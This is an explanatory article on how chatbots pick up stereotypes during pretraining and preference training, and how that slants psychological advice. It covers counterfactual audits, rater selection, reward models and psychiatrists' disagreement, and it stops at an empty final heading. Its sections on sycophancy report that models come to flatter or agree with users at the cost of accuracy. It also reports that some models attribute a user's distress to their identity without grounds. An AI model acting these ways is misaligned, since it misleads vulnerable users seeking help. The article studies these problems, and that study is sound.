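# Bias and stereotypes that language models learn from human feedback, and their effect on psychological advice

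## How is a chatbot trained to give advice, and what counts as bias in it?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from very large collections of text and then from people's ratings of their answers. They can pick up prejudice at either stage, and it can affect their replies to people who ask for help with anxiety, grief or depression. In an invented example, a user writes that their manager keeps adding shifts, that they lie awake until three most nights, and that they feel they are failing at everything. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, asks how long they have been sleeping this badly, and suggests a way to raise the workload with the manager. When the same message is sent again with "I'm gay" added at the start, the chatbot begins with how painful it must be to live with other people's rejection, recommends an LGBTQ support group, and gives the shifts only one line at the end.

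This user complained about shifts, but the second reply supplied a cause that the user never mentioned. The reply is kind and may even be right, since many gay people do face rejection. Suggesting that a user's identity causes their distress, when the user has not said so, can be called distress attribution. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models for it and found that several did it more often when the user named a marginalised identity.

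### Who asks chatbots for psychological help

Estimates range from under 3% to nearly half. They vary widely with the sampling method and the definition of mental health support, as *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* points out, so it helps to check who was surveyed and what they were asked.

Ten percent of American adults ever use a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a share of 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over. In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*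 (2026) reports that 19.2% had, or about 8.2 million people nationally, compared with 13.1% in the team's survey a year earlier, which used slightly different wording.

Commercial online panels can give much higher numbers. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that 35.2% of 1,805 American adults under 50 used AI for mental health support at least once a week. This seems inconsistent with Pew's finding, a few months later, that only 13% of people aged 30 to 49 ever do so. People who sign up for online panels probably use chatbots more than other people do, so Pew's figures deserve more weight for the population at large. At the other extreme, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 school students surveyed in England used chatbots this way.

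People in distress seem more likely to ask chatbots for psychological advice. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for mental health support, compared with almost half of users with severe psychological distress, according to Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026). A University of Bath study found that one in four students asks chatbots for mental health help, and that those with the lowest well-being are more likely to rely on them, according to Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026). In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of young people who used chatbots for advice had told no one, so few parents or therapists could notice a biased reply. Among these users, Black respondents had over five times the odds of White respondents of seeking advice at least monthly. That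 difference would matter a good deal here if it held up, but it rests on 16 Black users.

### From predicting text to giving advice

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, which is usually a transformer, a type of neural network. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains the design for non-specialists. The network cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes how relevant the other tokens are and gives the relevant ones more weight, so that "river" earlier in a sentence determines the meaning of "bank". It then computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds. If a message begins with "I'm gay", those words remain part of the input in every round. Whether they alter the reply depends on the model's parameters, the numbers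 that training adjusts.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given the message about the shifts, it might continue the complaint or reply as a stranger on a forum would, because text like that tends to follow such messages on the web.

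Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer users. People write example answers, and the model is trained on them until it produces similar ones. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, hired labellers wrote the examples. This stage probably helps explain why chatbots acknowledge a user's feelings and suggest seeing a therapist.

Next the developers collect preference data. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who judges answers, also called an annotator or labeller) ranks them or picks the better of two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a comparison between two answers is simple to collect but may hide how strongly the rater preferred the winner. The comparison also leaves out the rater's reason. A rater who looked at the two replies about the shifts and chose the one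 about rejection may have liked its warmth and paid no attention to the invented cause.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers use the preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts raters' approval. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot's model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Companies usually repeat it, revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies as they go.

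These later stages use very little of the computing. According to OpenAI figures cited by Türkoğlu, pretraining GPT-3, InstructGPT's predecessor, took 3,640 units of computation. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together add less than 2%. Yet labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The amount of computing used in a stage is therefore a poor guide to how much that stage shapes a chatbot's behaviour.

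Many developers now replace some of these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the pairs of answers to adjust the chatbot's model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning and still needs a source of scores. *WildTrace* (2026) explains that it drops the critic, an extra network that the older algorithm, PPO, uses to estimate how well an answer should score. Instead, GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the rest of the group.

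The grader that scores a chatbot's answers during training is often another AI model. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes this setup for a research assistant rather than a counselling chatbot. A fast AI judge scores every answer, and a second judge, GPT-4.1, rechecks the doubtful cases. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an AI grader can score far more answers than a person can, but it may also pass on its own biases. A stereotype can therefore enter a chatbot through a grader that learned it elsewhere, even if no human rater favoured it.

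### Bias, stereotype and stigma

Bias in advice is a systematic slant in a model's answers that the facts of the user's case do not justify. A single odd reply is an error, not a bias, and a difference between two replies is not enough to show bias, because some differences are good advice. For example, a user who came out and was thrown out by their parents needs a reply that addresses this, not one that covers only sleep. Goel and colleagues likewise say that attention to identity-related stress can be important for good support when it is relevant.

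A stereotype is a belief about a group that a person or a model applies to an individual without evidence about that individual. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) uses another definition from the research literature, in which stereotypes are traits that people broadly associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. The first definition works better for advice. The belief behind the invented reply is sympathetic, and research supports it as a statement about averages, since discrimination has documented effects on mental health. The mistake is assuming that the average applies to this user.

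Stigma means negative beliefs about people with a mental illness, such as that they are dangerous or to blame, and the wish to avoid them. Scholars divide it into labelling, stereotyping, separation and discrimination, a scheme Goel and colleagues adopt from earlier work on computing. For example, a landlord might hear that an applicant has schizophrenia (labelling), assume he is violent (stereotyping), see him as a different sort of person from the other tenants (separation) and turn him down (discrimination).

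We can distinguish three forms of bias that need quite different tests. One is bias about mental illness itself. For example, a chatbot might advise people against sharing a flat with anyone who has schizophrenia. If it gives every user the same advice, comparing groups of users would not reveal the bias, so a researcher has to examine the content of the advice.

Unequal treatment of groups can go unnoticed in a single reply. Each of the two replies about the shifts could pass as decent support on its own, and a reader would see the problem only by comparing them.

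Raters' preferences can also introduce bias that need not involve any social group. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, training will reward agreement. A model's tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy or good judgment is called sycophancy. It also makes users' ratings of advice hard to interpret. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice found it at least somewhat helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect flattery rather than the quality of the advice.

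These forms of bias can overlap. For example, a man with bipolar disorder might write that people like him ruin every family they join. If the chatbot's tendency to please users leads it to agree, its answer is also stigmatising.

### Changing one sentence and comparing the answers

The standard test for unequal treatment is the counterfactual audit. A researcher takes a message, changes only the writer's stated group, and compares the chatbot's answers. Since everything else stays the same, a consistent difference across many messages must come from the stated group.

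The audit by Goel and colleagues used social media posts, most of them from a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another. They excluded posts that already mentioned an identity of the relevant kinds, then made 16 versions of each remaining post. Fifteen began with an added sentence of the form "I'm [identity]", and one had no added sentence. Nine of the identities were marginalised, such as gay, Black, Muslim or disabled, and four were majority ones, such as straight or White. The other two, "student" and "teacher", tested whether any personal detail at all would change the reply. Each model answered every version under two different sets of background instructions, giving 25,824 answers per model for the 807 forum posts and another 16,000 for 500 posts from a second collection.

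Some of the message versions in this design are unnatural, because people rarely open a message about despair by saying that they are straight. A model may react to that oddness. An AI grader, GPT-5-nano, made the judgments that simple text matching could not, and it may have biases of its own. Goel and colleagues count the unsupported assumption as a harm in itself, because it misrepresents the person's experience. But they did not measure how such replies affect the people who receive them, because they reused old posts and the people who wrote them never saw the answers.

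A larger limit is that an audit of a finished chatbot can show that the label changed the answer, but not which stage of training is responsible. The reply about rejection might come from forum posts in the pretraining text, an example answer that a labeller wrote, or raters who liked that sort of sympathy, and any of these would produce the same pair of replies.

To tell them apart, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage. Outsiders can't get these copies for most commercial chatbots, but some developers publish them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares copies of OLMo 3, an open model, to study sycophancy. The model wrongly sided with the user more than twice as often after DPO, the preference stage, and the rate stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. This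 places the increase in the preference stage but doesn't show that human raters caused it. A preset heuristic supplied 125,000 of that stage's preference pairs, and an AI judge supplied another 125,000. Training on the judge's pairs alone led to less of this agreement than training on the heuristic's.

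## Which stereotypes does a model learn from text, before anyone rates its answers?

Pretraining teaches a model stereotypes the same way it teaches grammar, by adjusting the model's predictions until they match how often words occur together. In an invented example, a collection of text contains 1,000 sentences beginning "She has" and 1,000 beginning "He has". The next word is "depression" in 60 of the sentences about women and 30 of the sentences about men.

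For each sentence, the training program computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "depression" a probability of p after "She has", its average penalty for predicting whether that word comes next is

−[0.06 × log p + 0.94 × log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p is 0.06. After "He has", the best value is 0.03. Training pushes the model towards these values, so "depression" becomes twice as probable after "She has" as after "He has". The calculation doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true, fair or typical.

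Suppose the model is writing a story about a patient with depression and needs a pronoun. If it follows the same counts, "she" has a probability of 60 / (60 + 30), or about 67%. A program that picks words at random according to their probabilities will write "she" in about two stories out of three, but one that always picks the most likely word will write "she" in all of them. The preference for "she" can also spread to phrases that were rare in the text, because a neural network treats words with similar uses similarly.

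Real models seem to follow their text in roughly this way. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They counted how often the key words occurred near each other in samples of the models' pretraining text. The more strongly the text favoured the stereotyped pairing, the more strongly the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence, even after they corrected for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and significant from the 2,000th training step onwards.

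### Population rates and individual people

Doctors diagnose depression in women more often than in men. This difference in population rates is real, but diagnoses are an incomplete measure of who is ill. Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models* that men are less likely to seek help, and many go undiagnosed.

Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men receive the diagnosis in a given year. These figures, also invented, can't explain why a particular woman is unhappy, since they contain nothing about her job, her marriage or her sleep. Nor can they show that a particular man is well, because one man in twenty has the diagnosis and others never saw a doctor. A population rate can be a reasonable first guess about a stranger, but a user who describes their troubles has given much better evidence. A chatbot that still answers from the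 rate is applying a stereotype, even if the rate is correct.

How often people write about something can also differ from how often it happens. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (*Seeds of Stereotypes*, 2024) searched a large open collection of pretraining text for 18 diseases. Among the racial terms near a disease name, 45.7% were terms for Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Some of these terms probably referred to the colour black, and writers often mention race only when a person is not White.

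Hansen and colleagues also compared the text with patient cases written by GPT-4 and found that they matched only in part. GPT-4 exaggerated the text's link between Black patients and high blood pressure, but it over-represented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis even though the text under-represented them. GPT-4 may have learned that link indirectly, for instance through poverty. The comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

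In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested models whose pretraining text is public. The models' associations between diseases and demographic groups followed that text, and often disagreed with real disease rates for the 15 conditions that had official US figures. A model's fluent writing about who gets a disease is therefore weak evidence that it has the population rates right, and even weaker evidence that it is right about a particular person.

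### Gendered stigma in masked models and GPT-3.5

The early experiments on gender and mental health used masked language models, an older type that fills in a blanked word from the words on both sides. Lin and colleagues tested one such model, RoBERTa, on sentences such as "___ has depression", "___ is looking for a therapist for depression" and "___ takes medication for depression". They used 11 mental health conditions and, for comparison, 11 general health conditions such as cancer and diabetes. They added up the model's probabilities of filling the blank with female and male pronouns, nouns and first names.

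Female words got 32% in the mental health sentences and male words got 19%. This 13-point gap shrank to 4 points for the general conditions, so most of it was specific to mental health. The gap was widest in sentences about receiving treatment, which fits the pattern of men seeking less care.

To measure stigma, Lin and colleagues used psychology's attribution model, which divides public stigma into nine parts: blame, anger, pity, help, dangerousness, fear, avoidance, segregation and coercion. Its questionnaire describes Harry, a man with schizophrenia, and has 27 questions about the reader's attitude to him. The team turned these into sentences such as "I would feel aggravated by a ___ who has schizophrenia" and again compared female and male words for the blank.

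In the sentences about helping, RoBERTa assigned a probability of 11% to female words and 7% to male words. The team took this as a sign of the stereotype that men with mental illness get less help. That interpretation seems doubtful because RoBERTa favoured female words by a similar ratio in the plain mental health sentences, so a general preference for female words could explain both results.

Filling in blanks is also very different from giving advice, and the study covered only women and men. Its advantage over tests of chatbots is that RoBERTa had only been pretrained, so the model's preference for female words cannot have come from raters.

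A follow-up by Njoo, Janzen-Morel and colleagues, *Mental Health Stigma across Diverse Genders in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model gave stock replies when asked to choose between words like "man" and "woman", so the researchers offered it names instead. For example, it had to complete "BLANK has depression" with either "Susan" or "John".

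| Sentences about | Female name chosen, mental health conditions | Female name chosen, general conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Having a diagnosis | 51% | 39% |
| Looking for help | 54% | 41% |
| Getting treatment | 60% | 43% |

The 51% is not reliably different from an even split. The contrast between the columns is the best evidence, because a tendency to pick certain names or the first option should affect both columns.

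The team also had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how much invented patients needed mental health care. Among patients with a mental health diagnosis, it rated the need as high for 100% of non-binary people and 96% of men and women, a small gap. Their informal trials are more relevant to psychological advice. The model offered stress, anger and trauma as reasons why men and women might struggle, but for non-binary people it discussed only gender-related care, which looks like an early case of distress attribution.

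Njoo and colleagues had access only to the finished model, so they could not tell which stage of training led to its choices. Most of the names they used are common among White Americans. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so its results can't replace tests of stigma in current chatbots.

### Forum posts, clinical notes and counselling transcripts

Developers often adapt a model for mental health work by training it further on specialised text. Lin and colleagues compared RoBERTa with MentalRoBERTa, whose extra training text came from mental health forums on Reddit. The gap between female and male words was 13 points in RoBERTa and 5 in MentalRoBERTa. MentalRoBERTa also used more neutral words, including "OP", forum shorthand for the original poster. But it linked hostile attitudes more closely to women than to men. Female words got 25% and male words 14% in the sentences about anger, and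 6% and 3% in the sentences about blame.

ClinicalLongformer, a model trained on clinical notes, instead gave 60% of the probability to neutral words such as "patient". It slightly favoured male words (14%) over female words (10%), and its results for general illnesses were similar. The forum and clinical results both suggest that a model's gender gap can shrink because of how people write on a forum or in a hospital, even if what the model associates with women and men stays the same.

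None of these models had trained on counselling transcripts. Such transcripts would probably contain more women than men, since men seek therapy less often. They would also show therapists asking about causes before suggesting any, so training on them could either strengthen or weaken a model's stereotypes.

Medical text can also add its own biases. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes models pretrained on 89 billion tokens of healthcare text. In a test of opioid prescribing, these models overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and underprescribed for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns.

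### Comparing pretrained models with their finished versions

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of open models saved during training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language ability. It then stayed roughly level through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. On 65 sentence pairs about disability, the model favoured the stereotype 51% of the time before training and 75% after 5,000 steps.

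These scores call for some caution. Before it had learned anything from text, the same network favoured the stereotype in only 21% of the pairs about religion, so the wording of the sentences must affect the score. The tests also compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences, and a finished chatbot could keep the preference but still write even-handed answers.

Later training has a larger effect on what models write freely. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted gendered words near 220 occupations in the pretraining text of OLMo 7B, an earlier open model. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. The pretrained model exaggerated this imbalance. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model over-represented women in most occupations, though traditionally male jobs still had comparatively few women.

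Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 3. They asked for stories about workers without stating the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. But stereotypes about particular jobs persisted, with carpenters and mechanics still almost always male and secretaries and nurses mostly female.

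The two studies found opposite gender biases in pretrained models. OLMo 7B mentioned too few women, while OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in nearly all the occupations tested. Both teams had to word their prompts differently for the pretrained models, which cannot follow instructions reliably, and this may account for some of the change between pretraining and later stages.

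*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested the origin of biases more directly by swapping the fine-tuning data between pretrained models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The experiment covered cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment, so the result may not hold for social stereotypes.

Sycophancy is one bias that seems to start after pretraining. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined whether models change their answers when given cues such as a suggested answer. In four of five model families, the pretrained version changed its answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as the finished model.

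The evidence suggests that models usually first learn social stereotypes during pretraining. Pretraining also matters for later stages, because a reward model normally starts as a pretrained model and can inherit its values.

### Cleaning the text

Filtering the text before training has so far had inconsistent effects on stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to even on both of their tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised one test's stereotype score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Some of the apparent effects of filtering could be chance, because scores on that test varied by 3.94 points across ten training runs of a smaller model in which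 only the random seed changed.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed stereotyped sentences from a dataset and balanced how often it mentioned different groups. Models they fine-tuned on the cleaned text did not consistently score better on bias tests. Those models had already learned from ordinary text during pretraining, so the experiment shows that stereotypes are hard to undo but does not test whether clean text could prevent them.

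Filters can also remove harmless writing about the groups they should protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on web text and examined the sentences that at least one of them flagged. A blocklist of sexual terms caught 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Two student annotators judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on advice is unknown. But a model trained on few ordinary accounts of transgender people's lives would have little besides stereotypes to draw on when advising a transgender user.

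## Whose judgments train the reward model?

A reward model predicts the approval of particular people, so its scores depend on who those people are and what their employer told them to look for. OpenAI published one of the fullest accounts of such a group in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey. Of those, half were men, about three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

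With so few replies, 22% is about four people. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, so they don't show how many raters were gay or disabled, or had ever sought help for a mental illness. They are also a poor guide to later raters, because OpenAI's pool could change a good deal between projects. Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that the company's raters for a project on summarising text were "more likely to be White and American".

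OpenAI chose the InstructGPT raters partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. This probably removed careless workers, but it also favoured people who shared the researchers' sense of what is offensive.

OpenAI instructed raters to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. While the raters were producing the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first. In the final evaluation, they generally put truth and harmlessness first, especially in areas that OpenAI's instructions described as "high stakes", such as therapy.

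One instruction, that a helpful answer should not assume context the user hasn't given, applies directly to distress attribution. A rater who followed it should have marked down the reply that blamed rejection for a user's sleepless nights when the user had complained only about extra shifts. The form's check for prejudice was narrower. Raters ticked a box if an answer denigrated a protected class, so the check would miss a sympathetic stereotype. For borderline cases, raters were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, a standard poorly suited to advice about despair.

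### What companies have disclosed since

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families from five companies for details like these. The best information came from 2022 and 2023, and the companies mostly stopped publishing such details after that.

| Model family | Fullest account of its raters | In later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | About 40 contractors, with survey, screening and instructions | No further details |
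| Anthropic's Claude | US crowdworkers, 68% White and 10% LGBTQ+ | Outside platforms manage the workers; a general list of tasks |
| Meta's Llama | Tests of language skills and grasp of the guidelines, perhaps only for people writing example answers | No further details |
| Google's Gemini | Attention to diversity in "certain" projects | No further details |
| Google's Gemma | Human raters compared pairs of answers | No further details |
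| Alibaba's Qwen | Annotators ranked answers; a later list of criteria includes "debiasing" | Nothing on who they are |

Anthropic's early raters had much more freedom than OpenAI's. The company mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, in the hope of getting diverse data.

The company documents that Chalkidis surveyed, which run to August 2025, don't disclose how many people rate answers for the newest models, where those people live, or what instructions they receive about identity or mental illness. For the newest GPT and Claude models, the documents don't establish whether the companies used human preference data at all. Journalists have reported that companies outsource much of the rating work to poorer countries, but the companies' documents don't mention this.

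Ordinary users are another source of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's users in 193 countries could rate its answers, and describes this as a large gain in diversity. It may be, but the users who rate answers are self-selected, and they may rate a comforting reply highly before they know whether it helped.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the company's work on mental health by writing ideal answers, rating models' answers or giving broader advice. They belong to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad answers in sensitive conversations. The announcement doesn't include these guides, the clinicians'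 demographics or the number who did each job.

These clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Those percentages make their agreement look better than it is, because some of it would happen by chance. If two people judge at random and each calls 70% of answers desirable, they will agree on 58% of answers on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). OpenAI describes the reliability as only "fair".

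### Raters' beliefs and their labels

The clearest evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels comes from research on offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their politics and their views on free speech and race.

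People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Squaring the correlation suggests that beliefs on that one scale could account for about a third of the differences in these ratings. Race mattered less, with Black raters giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and White raters giving 3.59. A company that balances its pool of raters by race alone could therefore miss most of the relevant variation in their judgments.

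In a second study by the same team, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The link with racist beliefs appeared again. Conservative raters and those with more racist beliefs were also more likely to call African American English toxic, which could matter to a user who describes their troubles in that dialect. Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic text. Its scores on anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs, so a model trained on labels can match one group of raters more closely than another. However, rating a post's offensiveness is a different task from choosing the better of two replies to someone in distress, and all participants lived in the United States.

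DICES, a dataset for testing chatbot safety, addresses the same question for conversations with AI. *DICES Dataset* (2023) explains that the dataset collects many ratings for each item and keeps the spread of votes within each racial, age and gender group instead of a single verdict. The pool of raters is demographically balanced, and the ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that raters disagreed substantially and that their demographics systematically predicted how.

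PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024, likewise links people's choices between chatbot answers to information about who they are. Researchers can use such records to see whose preferences a model would learn. But Chalkidis found no sign that the large developers had adopted this kind of participatory data collection.

### When all the raters lean the same way

Differences between raters show up as disagreement, but a bias that all of them share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that working conditions could produce such a bias. Raters who spend their shifts reading about abuse and self-harm, under time pressure and with little support, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation over answers that ask questions or suggest a next step.

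Suppose 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Random errors tend to cancel out as a company collects more labels, but this shift stays at 3 points.

The usual quality check measures how often raters agree with one another. If strain moves them all towards the same answers, they will agree at least as often as before, so the check will miss the change. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same pool of raters would miss it too. OpenAI ran a similar test for InstructGPT, training reward models on four groups of raters and using them to predict the choices of a fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they were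 trained on. This is good evidence that they hadn't merely memorised a few people's tastes, but it can't rule out a bias common to all five groups, who came through the same vendors and screening.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a framework but no data, and the percentages above are illustrations. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less concerns people who compare chatbot answers. In the InstructGPT survey, by contrast, 18 of the 19 respondents found the work enjoyable, though they were replying to the company that paid them. The proposed pilot study would measure how much validation three versions of an open model offer in response to 200 prompts, but it could not show that tired or distressed raters caused any difference. To show that, researchers would need companies' records of individual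 raters or an experiment that varied the working conditions.

The arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, so it matters here even if the hypothesis about strain is wrong. If most raters assume that a gay user's unhappiness comes from rejection, they will agree about the reply to the overworked user, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

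Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts give a more dependable signal, using three psychiatrists chosen for their different specialities and approaches. The team wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, substance use and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages.

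The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote them.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers themselves:

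ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V(answers) is the variance between answers, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter overall, and V(rest) is the remaining variance, including from raters ranking the answers differently. If the three psychiatrists always gave identical scores, the ICC would be 1. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
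|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |

The empathy factor included freedom from stigma and bias, so the psychiatrists agreed poorly on the factor closest to this subject too.

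Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts lay an average of 0.598 points from the three raters' mean, and ratings of answers about self-harm lay 0.566 points from it. Jafari and colleagues describe the disagreement as worst on these two topics, which is nearly right, but it was marginally higher on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602. It was lowest on ADHD, at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale.

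In interviews afterwards, the raters gave some reasons. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Rater B worried more about cold answers that would make a person close the chat and never try again, and remarked that there is no objective test for a good response. Rater C thought that a response suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did so, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 for boundaries. Rater A was satisfied on boundaries if an answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

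Averaging such ratings can teach a reward model to favour an answer that no psychiatrist thought best. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a warm answer 5 and a cautious answer 2, another gives them 2 and 5, and both give a noncommittal answer 4. The averages are 3.5, 3.5 and 4, so the noncommittal answer wins. Sometimes that will be a sensible compromise, but the company has made a clinical decision by averaging the ratings, probably without noticing. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still combine the same conflicting views. By the standard formula, about 16 raters like these would bring the ICC of the average rating for boundaries up to 0.60.

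Developers who train on comparisons instead of scores avoid part of the problem. If one psychiatrist marks every answer a point lower than another, both still prefer the same answers, yet the ICC counts the difference in strictness as disagreement. But comparisons would not help much with boundaries. Rater C saw almost no difference between the answers, so Rater A's looser standard would determine the preferred answer in most pairs.

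There are other reasons to doubt that the low figures reflect only a conflict between philosophies. The ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality, because V(answers) is then small. This probably affected the harm ratings, where Rater C's averages were 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues take these averages to mean that C saw more danger. But a 5 on their rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C seems to have found the answers safe, though inadequate in other ways. The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement about boundaries. A score of 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, so there was no obvious score for an answer that had no disclaimer but stayed within its role.

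The ratings of three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can show that careful experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often they do or whether a safety-first psychiatrist would generally rate as Rater A did. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study also can't tell whether a rater's scores reflect a settled philosophy or inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues accept most of these limits and call their result an existence proof. Agreement was also only fair among OpenAI's much larger group of clinicians, which makes it less likely that these three were unusual.

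### AI graders and written principles

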